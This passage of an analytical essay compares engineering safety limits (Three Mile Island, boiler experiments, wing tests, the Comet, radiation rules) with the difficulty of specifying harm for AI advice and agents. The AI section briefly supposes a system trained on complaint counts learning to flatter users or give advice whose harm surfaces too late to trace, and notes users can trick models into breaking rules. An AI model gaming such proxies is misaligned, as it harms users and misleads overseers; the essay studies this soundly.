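When there are no steam bubbles in the circuit, the pressurizer level tracks the total amount of water. Once the water boils, the level can rise even while water escapes, if the bubbles grow faster than the water drains. If the circuit loses 50 cubic metres of water and gains 50 cubic metres of steam bubbles, the reading does not change.

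The operators' training made the mistake worse. It had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure is hard to control without a steam cushion. When they saw the level rising, they cut the flow of emergency water to a reactor that was losing water.

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) found that the relief valve's light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. About 120,000 litres of coolant, more than a third of the circuit's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes.

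There were other signs of the leak, but nobody in the control room recognised what they meant. The pipe below the relief valve reached 141 °C, and one emergency procedure gave 93 °C as the sign of an open valve. But a slightly leaking valve had kept that pipe near 93 °C before the accident, and the shift supervisor attributed the higher readings to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The neutron count also rose as steam displaced water in the core, and the coolant pumps shook because they were pumping steam as well as water.

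Pressure and temperature alone could have shown that the water was close to boiling. Water boils at about 345 °C at 155 bar but at about 286 °C at 70 bar, so water at 300 °C can start to boil without getting hotter if the pressure falls far enough. The control room displayed both, but the Kemeny Commission found that nothing there directly indicated that the combination meant the coolant was turning to steam.

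An NRC task force concluded, in documents the agency released (NRC, 1984), that in hindsight the instruments had provided enough information to indicate a reduced water level and an overheating core. It also blamed the instruments' limited range and scattered locations. The Kemeny Commission noted that several instruments went off scale, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind. Both accounts can be right. Observability guarantees only that someone with the correct model and enough time can determine the state from the readings, and the operators' model assumed that the circuit contained no bubbles.

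The accident developed slowly enough for operators to take the necessary actions, which were quick. They could have closed the block valve or left the emergency pumps running at any point in the first two hours. Almost all the delay came from working out what was wrong. The Kemeny Commission suggested that designers had concentrated on large breaks, which leave operators little time to act, and had neglected what operators would need in a small, slow leak.

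Other investigators called operator error the fundamental cause. The Commission agreed that the core would have survived if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, even with the valve stuck open, but it put much of the blame on their training, the procedures, the control room and the failure to pass on earlier warnings. Those warnings support the Commission's view. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, as it later did at Three Mile Island, and operators interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power could uncover the core, but no new instructions reached the operators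 at Three Mile Island.

The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods. Almost all the radioactive iodine released from the fuel stayed inside the plant, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects on workers or the public.

### The instruments required afterwards

The NRC required every reactor to reliably indicate whether its relief and safety valves were actually open, using a position detector or a measurement of flow in the discharge pipe. Operating reactors had complied by January 1980. The NRC's task force also recommended that every pressurised-water reactor have a saturation meter, which shows how close the coolant is to boiling, and warned operators not to rely on the meter alone.

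Measuring the cooling of the core was harder. The NRC asked for an indication that would give advance warning of inadequate cooling, detect it whether the coolant was being pumped or boiling away, and never raise a false alarm because of something unrelated. The indication had to cover everything from normal operation to a completely uncovered core. The evaluation had to include water level and other evidence, such as temperatures at the top of the core. The main display had to show those temperatures up to at least 982 °C. Because the proposed measurement methods still needed development, the NRC moved its deadline from January 1981 to January 1982. It also wanted each new display checked for its effect on operators, in case the extra information caused new errors.

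Even a purpose-built instrument could mislead when used outside the conditions it was designed for. In 1988 the operator of one plant told the NRC that its coolant indicators stayed between 85 and 90 percent whenever the main pumps were running. The indicators compared pressures along a section of pipe, and the moving water disturbed the comparison. The operator objected to calling this a measurement of level, because the system was meant only to track the trend in the amount of coolant.

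## How failure thresholds are found and what margins cover

The maker of compressor 16 could calculate the strength of its tank from published figures for steel. The people who built boilers for American steamboats in the 1820s had no such figures and disagreed about what made boilers explode. By 1838, these explosions had killed more than two thousand people. It took years of experiments to find out what a boiler could withstand. Aircraft manufacturers still break wings to find out how much the wings can withstand.

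### The Franklin Institute's boilers

In 1824 the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats, but the proposal failed. Little time was left in the session, and *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that there was almost no information about engines and boilers to base a law on. That year, mechanics and inventors in Philadelphia founded the Franklin Institute. In 1830 it appointed a committee to study boiler explosions, and the Treasury Department paid for the experiments, the first technical research the federal government funded.

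In some wrecked boilers, plates had torn straight across while every rivet held, and many engineers doubted that steam pressure alone could do that. One theory was that water touching red-hot plates split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Another was that fresh water pumped into a boiler that had run low flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Many people also believed that a slow rise in pressure would only open a seam, so a violent explosion must have a sudden cause. If they were right, a safety valve would offer little protection.

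The committee tested these ideas on small boilers. When it injected water into overheated steam, the pressure fell, and more water made it fall further. The committee concluded that the hot plates could not have produced an explosive mixture of gases. Iron and copper vessels exploded violently when the committee raised the pressure gradually, so ordinary pressure was enough to explain the wrecks. Properly weighted safety valves opened close to the calculated pressure, but the taps that crews used to judge the water level were unreliable.

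A second group of experimenters pulled strips of boiler metal apart at different temperatures. Copper lost a quarter of its strength by about 290 °C, half by 430 °C and two thirds by 540 °C. Iron became slightly stronger at first, then weakened, and had less than half its cold strength when red-hot. This explained why low water was dangerous. Plates with no water behind them overheated and would burst at a lower pressure, possibly lower than the pressure already in the boiler.

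Congress was slow to use these results. An 1838 law required inspections but set no pressure limit or pressure test. The Steamboat Act of 1852 had both. For a new boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates, it set a limit of 110 pounds per square inch (7.6 bar) and required inspectors to test the boiler every year with water at one and a half times that pressure (165 pounds per square inch). Its other changes included reform of the engineers' profession, new safety devices and a federal inspection service (Bernhardt, 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*).

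*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of steamboat explosions, deaths and traffic, finds that the 1852 law, unlike the 1838 law, sharply reduced explosions at first. It also finds that travel had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and suggests that the government's research may have done more good than its regulation. Since the improvement began before the government's experiments, boiler builders must have learned a good deal from experience too.

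### Breaking wings on purpose

Aircraft design also uses the ratio of one and a half, which has been standard in the United States since the 1930s. It is the ratio of ultimate load to limit load, the two values that investigators compared with the load on flight 587's fin. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010) also requires an airliner's structure to carry limit load without harmful permanent bending. An air tank can be six times stronger than it needs to be because it stands on a workshop floor, but a wing that strong would be too heavy to be useful. Designers therefore aim just above 1.5 and need to know the breaking point accurately.

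Engineers first calculate the load at which a wing will fail, then check the calculation by bending a full-size wing. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke at 154 percent of limit load, according to its *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*.

In Airbus's February 2006 test of the A380, the wing passed limit load, as AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reported, but broke just before reaching ultimate load. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* quotes Airbus's head of engineering as putting the break at between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* gives 145 percent, which is 3.3 percent short of ultimate load, and places the fracture between the two engine mountings, after the wing had bent by more than 7 metres. The co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company told Flight International that Airbus would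 not repeat the test and might only have to reinforce the wing locally. Regulators certified the aircraft that December.

The A380 wing broke a few percent below the 1.5 times limit load that Airbus had expected it to survive. The test therefore didn't demonstrate compliance, but it was good evidence that engineers can predict when a wing will break. Predictions can be much worse for unfamiliar materials. An experimental wing box made of graphite fibre and epoxy broke at 1.25 times limit load, apparently at the end of one of its stiffeners.

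### What the margin has to absorb

A destructive test measures the strength of one wing. Other wings of the same design differ slightly in strength because metal and workmanship vary, and each aircraft meets different gusts. This variation takes up part of the margin, and a simple calculation shows how much.

Let strength *R* have a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 8, and let load *Q* have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The wing breaks if *Q* exceeds *R*. If the two are independent and follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), then *R* − *Q* does too, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(64 + 100), or 12.8. Engineers divide one by the other to get a reliability index:

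*β* = (150 − 100) / √(8² + 10²) ≈ 3.9

So the average wing under the average load is 3.9 standard deviations from failure, and the chance of failure is about 5 in 100,000. The table shows what happens when the strength is better known, less well known, or lower than the designers think.

| Mean strength | Deviation of strength | Index | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 (known exactly) | 5.0 | 3 in 10 million |
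| 150 | 8 | 3.9 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 150 | 24 | 1.9 | 3 in 100 |
| 120 | 8 | 1.6 | 6 in 100 |

An uncertain failure threshold uses up the margin even if the average estimate of it is correct. When the deviation of a wing's strength rises from 8 to 24, with the mean strength still at 150, failure becomes more than 500 times as likely. A designer who looked only at the ratio of mean strength to mean load would consider the wings equally safe, because it is one and a half in both cases. To bring the risk back down, the designer would have to raise the mean strength to about 201, twice the mean load.

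Real wings are much safer than these figures suggest, because designers apply the factor of 1.5 to limit load, not to the average load. The calculation also relies on the far ends of two bell curves, where there are hardly any data. Nobody could confirm a failure rate of 5 in 100,000 by breaking wings, since it would take tens of thousands of them. And the calculation covers only variation that someone has thought to include, so it would not have accounted for the rudder reversals on American Airlines flight 587.

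### The Comet

If a structure weakens in service, its failure threshold drops closer to the loads it carries, while the limit stays the same. This happened to the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. One Comet broke up near Elba in January 1954 and another off southern Italy in April, killing 56 people in total. The first had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the second only 900.

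De Havilland had pressurised a section of the cabin to twice its working pressure without bursting it, so the margin seemed large. But an airliner's cabin expands slightly on every climb and contracts on every descent, and repeated stress can make cracks grow in metal that would easily bear the same stress once, a process called metal fatigue. De Havilland knew about fatigue and had cycled the pressure in its test section about 18,000 times before the metal failed.

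After the crashes, government researchers at Farnborough in England put a Comet that had been in service into a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised its cabin. The cabin failed after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, when a crack spread from the corner of an opening in its wall. De Havilland's test section had lasted longer mainly because the company had already used it for an overload test. The overload had stretched the metal at the most highly stressed corners and left it slightly compressed once the pressure came off, which slowed the growth of cracks. Aircraft in service had never had so large an overload, so the threshold de Havilland had measured accurately for its test section did not apply to them.

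No instrument on board could have shown the danger, because cabin pressure was normal. The missing variable was the number of flights, which manufacturers now test for separately. Boeing used one 777 airframe for the test that broke the wings and another for fatigue. Boeing (1997) reports that a hundred computer-controlled hydraulic actuators applied the loads of taxiing, manoeuvres, gusts and cabin pressure to the second airframe for the equivalent of 120,000 flights, or 60 years of service.

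### The ATR 72 at Roselawn

Fatigue lowered the Comet's failure threshold over many months, but ice lowered one on an ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, in less than half an hour. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) describes that accident, the crash of American Eagle flight 4184 at Roselawn, Indiana, on 31 October 1994, which killed all 68 people on board.

The aircraft had been circling at 10,000 feet for 24 minutes, at times in freezing drizzle and freezing rain. Unknown to the crew, a ridge of ice had formed behind the rubber boots that inflate to break ice off the front of the wing. The ridge was in front of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft. According to the NTSB, the crew had just retracted the flaps and begun to descend when the angle of attack rose past 5 degrees. The ailerons suddenly moved by themselves, the autopilot disconnected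 and the aircraft rolled sharply.

Normally the passing air pushes an aileron back towards its neutral position. If the flow separates from the wing ahead of the aileron, the force can reverse and pull it further from neutral. ATR, the manufacturer, had met this problem during development. The pilots' union ALPA (2022), in comments on the accident that the FAA has put online, describes flight tests in which the force needed to hold an aileron in place fell rapidly above an angle of attack of 12 to 14 degrees. ATR therefore fitted a stall protection system and small fins that help keep the airflow attached to the wing.

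ATR had found a threshold by testing and built protection around it. The ridge of ice lowered that threshold to about 5 degrees, below the angle at which the stall warning would sound. The protection could fail even when the angle-of-attack sensors were accurate, because it compared their readings with a limit that no longer applied.

The NTSB and the FAA disagreed about whether anyone should have foreseen the Roselawn accident. The NTSB found that earlier incidents had shown the effects of ice behind the de-icing boots, and that the aileron problem had gone uncorrected since early in the ATR's history of icing incidents. The FAA replied that Roselawn involved a new phenomenon that the industry did not understand well, which it linked to water droplets larger than those in the certification rules. It argued that in all but one of the earlier incidents, the aircraft had stalled at or only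 slightly below the stall-warning angle used in icing.

The FAA's point explains why the warning angle had looked adequate, but it also shows that the certification tests supported a threshold only for the droplet sizes in the rules. Pilots had no instrument for detecting larger droplets. The NTSB proposed a flight test to determine whether a wing was prone to aileron reversal, both with and without ice. In 2014 the FAA added freezing drizzle and freezing rain to the conditions that designers of some new airliners must consider.

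### Radiation limits

Regulators set limits for some hazards even though nobody has found a failure threshold. Such a limit, called a policy limit, marks how much risk they are willing to accept. A limit that AI developers place at a chosen percentile of a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, is also a policy limit. Radiation protection uses policy limits as well as limits based on thresholds, and the same regulator explains both.

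Radiation doses are measured in rem, a unit that accounts for the biological effect of different kinds of radiation. American rules allow a worker 5 rem a year and a member of the public 0.1 rem. Natural sources give the average American about 0.3 rem a year. The NRC distinguishes two kinds of injury. Tissue effects, such as skin burns, appear only above a certain dose, which researchers can establish by observation or experiment. Regulators can set a limit some way below that dose and be confident the injury will not occur. Stochastic effects, chiefly cancer, occur at random. A higher dose makes cancer more likely but does not make it more severe.

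Even a threshold for tissue effects can turn out to be less certain than it seemed. To prevent cataracts, the NRC limits the dose to the lens of the eye to 15 rem a year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most countries follow, now puts the threshold at roughly 50 rem, and some research suggests that there may be none. The NRC considers its limit sufficient for now because it is less than half the new threshold. But the ICRP applies its threshold to the accumulated dose, so a worker who received the NRC's annual limit every year would exceed the threshold in the fourth year.

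For cancer, the NRC uses the linear no-threshold model. It assumes that the added risk is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero:

added risk = *k* × dose

The ICRP puts *k* for fatal cancer at about 5 percent per 100 rem. The added risk is therefore about 1 in 400 for a worker who receives 5 rem, and about 1 in 20,000 for a member of the public who receives 0.1 rem. A dose of 4.9 rem is almost exactly as dangerous as a dose of 5. When the NRC last revised these rules thoroughly, in 1991, it chose the worker limit by comparing the risk of fatal cancer with the risk of death in other industries. The ICRP looked at similar evidence and recommended an average of 2 rem a year over five years, with no more than 5 in any single year. Both limits are defensible, because measurements cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

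If every rem adds the same risk, as the model assumes, reducing a dose is worthwhile even below the limit, whereas there is little to gain from running a tank at 9 bar if it is sound at 10. This is why American rules require operators not only to comply with the limit but also to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. The limit alone would allow a worker to receive 5 rem a year for forty years, a total of 200 rem, which by the same arithmetic carries a 10 percent risk of fatal cancer.

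### The dispute over the no-threshold model

The evidence for the model comes largely from atomic bomb survivors, among whom cancer rises in proportion to dose down to about 10 rem. At lower doses, any added cancers are too few to distinguish from those with other causes. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers without such exposure. Detecting an added risk of 1 in 400 at two standard deviations would require comparing about 200,000 exposed people with as many unexposed people. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the added risk, so a dose of 0.1 rem would require about 500 million people in each group, more than live in the United States.

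Critics of the model argue that cells repair much of the damage from small doses, so a straight line overstates the danger. Some also believe that small doses are beneficial. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the model. The petitioners also wanted to raise the limit for workers to 10 rem and give the public the same limit. The NRC denied the petitions in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported using the claimed benefit as a basis for regulation.

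In May 2025 an executive order stated that the linear model and ALARA lacked a sound scientific basis. It told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, which would treat doses below a fixed value as acceptable without further effort to reduce them. The NRC kept the linear model in the proposed rule it published in July 2026. It accepts that DNA repair complicates the picture at low doses but finds no alternative ready for use. It also cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem. If that is right, the worker limit of 5 rem is at least five times any such threshold, so it cannot provide a margin below it.

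The proposed rule would nevertheless remove ALARA. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, describes its replacement, a series of steps below the unchanged limits. Employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem. They could decline further protection by showing that it cost more than a reasonable price, for example $5,200 for each rem avoided per person. The NRC argues, as the American Nuclear Society has, that ALARA has in practice come to mean "as low as possible", at great expense and with little benefit. The Union of Concerned Scientists sees no technical or practical reason for the change. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses.

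The two sides disagree more about what to do when nobody can measure the harm than about the biology. The NRC objects to ALARA mostly because of cost and inconsistent enforcement, and in its own account of the science it still gives no dose at which the risk of cancer begins. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the date for the final rule.

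## Harms that depend on meaning and context

Regulators can limit radiation without knowing of a harmless dose because badges on workers' clothing measure their exposure. No similar device measures how much harm a piece of advice will do, because the harm depends on who reads the advice, what they already know and what they do next.

### One sentence and three readers

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Take two 500-milligram tablets of paracetamol every six hours." This is ordinary advice for a healthy adult with flu. If a parent gives that amount to a 12-kilogram toddler, each dose is more than five times what a doctor would prescribe. An adult who also takes a cold remedy may exceed the safe amount without noticing, because many cold remedies contain paracetamol.

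Semantic harm is harm that depends on what an output means to someone in a context, not on its physical form. If three readers receive the same characters, and one recovers while the other two come to harm, nothing in the characters accounts for the difference.

Variables are sufficient only if their values determine whether harm occurs, a test that airspeed and rudder angle failed on American Airlines flight 587. For a text *t* and a context *c*, meaning the reader and the situation, let *H*(*t*, *c*) be 1 if the text leads to injury and 0 if it does not. Anything a filter computes from the text alone, such as its length, its vocabulary or a danger score, is a function *v*(*t*) and has the same value for all three readers. But *H*(*t*, *c*) is 0 for the adult with flu and 1 for the toddler, so no list of variables computed from the text alone is sufficient. Conversely, translating the sentence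 into Welsh changes almost every character but leaves the toddler in the same danger.

Whether this sentence causes harm depends on a few facts about the reader and the situation that the text doesn't contain. A pharmacist who knows the patient's weight, liver function and other medicines can express most of the hazard as a dose in milligrams per kilogram per day, which has well-established limits. But a chatbot has these facts only if the reader supplies them, and other questions need other facts, such as what a wall supports when someone asks whether it is safe to knock down. The designers of a general AI system would need a list of variables for each subject that people ask about, whereas aircraft designers need one for each way an aircraft can fail.

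### The drone and the sepsis patient

John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York contrast a drone with an AI system that advises doctors on sepsis. An AI controller may fly the drone badly enough to stall it, but speed and angle of attack are measurable, so a separate device can keep both within limits without any knowledge of how the AI chooses its commands. They call this extrinsic control, because it acts from outside the AI. Extrinsic control often can't prevent harm from bad advice on treating sepsis, because the harm is done before any outside measurement shows it. Safety then depends on intrinsic control, which works within the AI system.

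Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little fluid can leave the organs without enough blood, and too much can collect in the lungs. A monitor shows blood pressure continuously, but kidney damage may take many hours to appear in a blood test. Even then, the test doesn't show whether the AI's advice or the infection caused the damage.

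The failure threshold is also missing. The University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?* points out that doctors have yet to define the optimum treatment for sepsis. The designers of an AI that advises on sepsis treatment have no known value beyond which its advice becomes wrong, unlike a drone's designers, who can use a wind tunnel to find the angle at which its wing stalls. Withholding the advice isn't safe either, because untreated sepsis gets worse.

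Measurable limits can prevent some harms from general AI but not others. A hospital can use extrinsic control by capping the rate at which a pump delivers a drug, whatever the AI recommends. The cap prevents a gross overdose, but a recommendation can stay within every cap and still be wrong for the patient. A doctor who reviews the recommendation might catch the error by understanding the case, which no gauge can do.

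The York group proposes assessing an AI system together with its setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025) sets out how to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its whole-system approach applies to both narrow and general-purpose AI and keeps older norms of safety engineering, such as sensitivity to context. By that standard, nobody can judge whether a model's advice on sepsis is safe without knowing which patients it concerns and who will act on it.

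### The chatbot that must never give harmful advice

Dalrymple and colleagues, who want mathematical guarantees for AI systems, concede much of this. They ask how anyone could turn the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice into a safety specification. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world in complicated ways, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. To judge the paracetamol sentence, the model would have to include the toddler and the cold remedy.

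A rule could avoid modelling the reader by forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful. But verifying compliance would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, which is difficult when its workings are opaque. The rule would also permit honest mistakes. A chatbot that assumed every reader was an adult could send the parent the paracetamol sentence without breaking the rule.

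Harm also has vague boundaries, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that people sometimes disagree about whether someone has been harmed at all. A patient who learns from a chatbot that an illness is probably fatal may be devastated, or may be grateful for the time to prepare. Engineers rarely have this problem with a pressure vessel, because they agree on what counts as a rupture.

A developer could instead choose a proxy easier to define and measure, such as the number of users who report that advice hurt them. In ordinary use, fewer reports probably mean less harm. But a system trained to minimise reports might learn to flatter users so that they don't complain, or to favour advice whose bad effects appear too late for anyone to trace them to the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

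When a system selects outputs by a proxy for harm, the actual harm can fall by less than the proxy score. Suppose each possible output has a true harm *h* and a proxy score *s* = *h* + *u*, where *u* is an error independent of *h*. If *h* and *u* both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and the same spread, the expected harm of an output with score *s* is *s*/2. An output that scores 6 units below average therefore has an expected harm only 3 units below average, because searching for low scores also selects for errors that make outputs look safer than they are. If large errors are more common than the bell curve implies, the best-scoring outputs may be hardly safer than average ones.

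The reactor operators use the rise in water temperature as a proxy for power, which fails if the water boils. Unlike the water, a capable AI system under pressure to score well does something close to searching for conditions in which the reading looks good. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a safety specification for such a system may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable.

They discuss several remedies, each of which fits physical hazards better than advice:

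- **Learning the specification from human data.** Most kinds of data fit many different accounts of what people want, and even an infinite amount would not show which is right.
- **A conservative specification, one that is sufficient for safety but not necessary.** An example is to require that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. That suits a system that proves theorems, but people ask for advice because they want it to influence what they do.
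- **Specifying the whole system instead of its parts.** Nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can specify that a car must not hit one. This works because a collision is a physical event. With a chatbot, the whole system includes the reader.

Their own sketch of a medical AI is incomplete. Its specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations, and its world model covers the human body and environmental causes of disease. But doctors have not settled what counts as effective treatment for sepsis, and the sketch doesn't account for patients who misread the advice.

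Dalrymple and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. This is a fair point about guarantees, but training, testing and human review can reduce harm without guaranteeing its absence. The difficulty of specifying harm is therefore a bigger problem for a method that depends on a specification.

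### What an open-ended agent should be doing

An AI agent that acts on its own for long periods raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2022 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called for hundreds of pages of specifications describing, for each area of use, how an AI system should behave and what errors are tolerable. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes argues that this would not work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could do what the most capable people do. Byrnes worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at an engineering firm that built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's corona.

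His colleagues first established exactly what a device had to do in every situation that mattered and which temperatures, vibrations and loads it would meet. They built models that predicted its performance from the tolerances of its components, then compared the predictions with large amounts of test data to find anything the models had left out. A typical specification stated how many milliseconds could pass between a sensor's reports of a quantity, and how much noise and drift were allowed.

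Byrnes then imagines an AGI whose owner wants it to found a company and build it into a giant, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. When Bezos started it in 1994, nobody could have specified how he should run a cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. An agent like this is valuable because it does things nobody has thought of, so nobody can write down in advance what it should be doing at a given moment.

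Envelope protection specifies only what a system must not do. Airbus's flight computers, for example, limit the angle of attack without any instructions about where the aircraft should go. Byrnes argues that a list of prohibitions would not be enough for an AI agent. If the agent obeys only the letter of the list, a clever one will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it reliably obeys the spirit, the single prohibition "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages, but nobody knows how to build an agent that obeys it with the reliability that engineers expect of a bridge.

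This is convincing for prohibitions that need interpretation, such as "don't break the law", but weaker for those that refer to physical conditions. One reader of Byrnes's essay cited Nancy Leveson, who applies control theory to industrial accidents, and suggested specifying the unwanted outcomes and the states in which they become possible. For example, if lightning must never strike a machine, its designers can forbid the machine to be outdoors in a thunderstorm, and "outdoors" needs little interpretation. But the states in which semantic harm is possible include almost every conversation.

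Another reader noted that AI companies already write long specifications for how their chatbots should answer requests for medical advice or for help with a biological weapon, and that these documents grow as the models improve. That counts against Byrnes's claim that a long list adds nothing. Worked examples help a new employee grasp the spirit of an instruction, and they may help a model too. But these documents guide the model's judgement without specifying a measured value at which a separate device could intervene.

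Byrnes also distinguishes reliability from robustness. A car may be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. He accepts that a language model can be very reliable at a specific task in a given situation, but notes that users can trick every model made so far into breaking its rules. A nuclear operator must by law keep the plant within the conditions that engineers have analysed, but an agent that is supposed to do things nobody has thought of will operate outside the conditions anyone has analysed whenever it does its job well.

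### Young's information argument

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a stronger claim, that a complete specification of harm is impossible in principle. The argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let *O* be the true classification of a case as harmful or harmless, and let *I* be what the specification tells us about that case. The entropy *H*(*O*) is the average uncertainty about the true answer:

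*H*(*O*) = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

where the sum runs over the possible answers and *p* is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information *I*(*O*;*I*) is the part of that uncertainty that the specification removes. Young's theorem states that

*I*(*O*;*I*) < *H*(*O*).

The proof's first step is that harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. The second step is that the two sides therefore can't be equal, because the specification would then fully determine harm.

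Whether the inequality is strict depends on an assumption, which the definition of mutual information brings out:

*I*(*O*;*I*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O*|*I*)

Here *H*(*O*|*I*) is the uncertainty about harm that remains once the specification's verdict is known. It is never negative, so the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy. The mutual information is smaller than the entropy only if *H*(*O*|*I*) is greater than zero, meaning that the specification leaves it uncertain in some cases whether there is harm. The first step of the proof assumes this when it treats harm as containing information that the specification lacks.

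Being external to a specification is not enough to make the inequality strict. A coin tossed in the next room is external to a notebook, but if an observer writes down every result correctly, the notebook contains all the information about the tosses, and both sides of the inequality equal 1 bit per toss. A later summary, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), adds the condition that *H*(*O*) is greater than zero and relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing evidence cannot increase the information it carries. The coin also meets that condition. The theorem implies only that a specification can contain no more information about harm than the evidence behind it, so the inequality is strict only if the evidence is incomplete or the specification loses some of it.

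The assumption is plausible for harm. Young gives the example of an AI system that must minimise harm in an emergency and can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Even if it could predict every medical outcome, people would disagree about which choice does less harm. Young measures this ambiguity as "semantic entropy", which applies the same formula to the different meanings people give a word. If a third of people took "harm" to mean physical injury, a third emotional distress and a third economic damage, its semantic entropy would be about 1.6 bits. In structural engineering, by contrast, the gap between a specification and reality is small and measurable, because engineers know how stress acts on a material. The theorem describes what follows if a word is ambiguous, so evidence that "harm" is ambiguous has to come from how people use the word.

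Young suggests estimating the entropy *H*(*O*) from how much people disagree when they label cases. If the estimate were 0.8 bits for 1,000 emergency cases and the specification captured 0.4 bits, the gap would be 0.4 bits. But disagreement and entropy are different quantities. If half the cases were harmful and everyone agreed on which ones, *H*(*O*) would be 1 bit despite the lack of disagreement.

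Pressure limits are also incomplete specifications. The 10 bar limit on compressor 16 rules out 30 bar, which its tank would almost certainly have survived, and does not give the pressure at which the tank bursts, 61 bar. The limit works because it errs on the safe side. Mutual information does not distinguish safe errors from dangerous ones. For example, suppose an AI system could take 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, so that *H*(*O*) is about 0.47 bits. The last column gives *I*(*O*;*I*)/*H*(*O*), which Young calls the safety-capability ratio.

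| Specification | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions forbidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids everything | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 of 100 | 400 of 900 | 0.23 |
| Accurate but not cautious | 10 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0.83 |
| Exactly the wrong way round | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 1 |

In the table, the two specifications that allow no harm have the lowest ratios, although Young proposes that a lower ratio indicates a more dangerous system. The specification that allows every harmful action has a perfect ratio, because a verdict that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. The theorem rules out a specification that separates harmful from harmless actions exactly, but envelope protection has never needed one.

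Envelope protection requires that moving a limit in one direction makes the system safer. Engineers who doubt their figures for a tank can lower the pressure limit, because less pressure is always safer for the wall. A doctor who is unsure how much fluid to give a sepsis patient cannot make the treatment safer simply by giving less. A chatbot cannot always reduce risk by refusing to answer either, because someone who asks whether chest pain calls for an ambulance may die without an answer. Young expects physical harms to be easier to specify than psychological ones, and the later summary proposes hardware that would limit a machine's speed, force and reach regardless of what its software does.

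### Dickson's objections

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have raised similar doubts about its world model. Andrew Dickson (2024) notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, so its guarantee holds only for a simplified representation of the world, and perhaps only for a short time. For example, engineers used formal verification to show that the computer system of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults. This did not prove that the physical landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail on the way. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk of losing a Mars mission to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

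He also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He thinks that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

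Dickson thinks misinformation is an even harder problem. A chatbot's reply might end up on social media, in a political speech or in an email to a stranger, so the designers would not know whose mind to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead people out of context, so even a perfect test for truth would not identify misinformation.

Finally, a model needs data about its starting state. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce about a million times as much. Dickson concludes that nobody will have the starting data to prove much about systems that interact with people. He accepts that engineers can estimate how likely a bridge or a drone is to fail, but he objects to calling such estimates guarantees.

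### Ammann's reply

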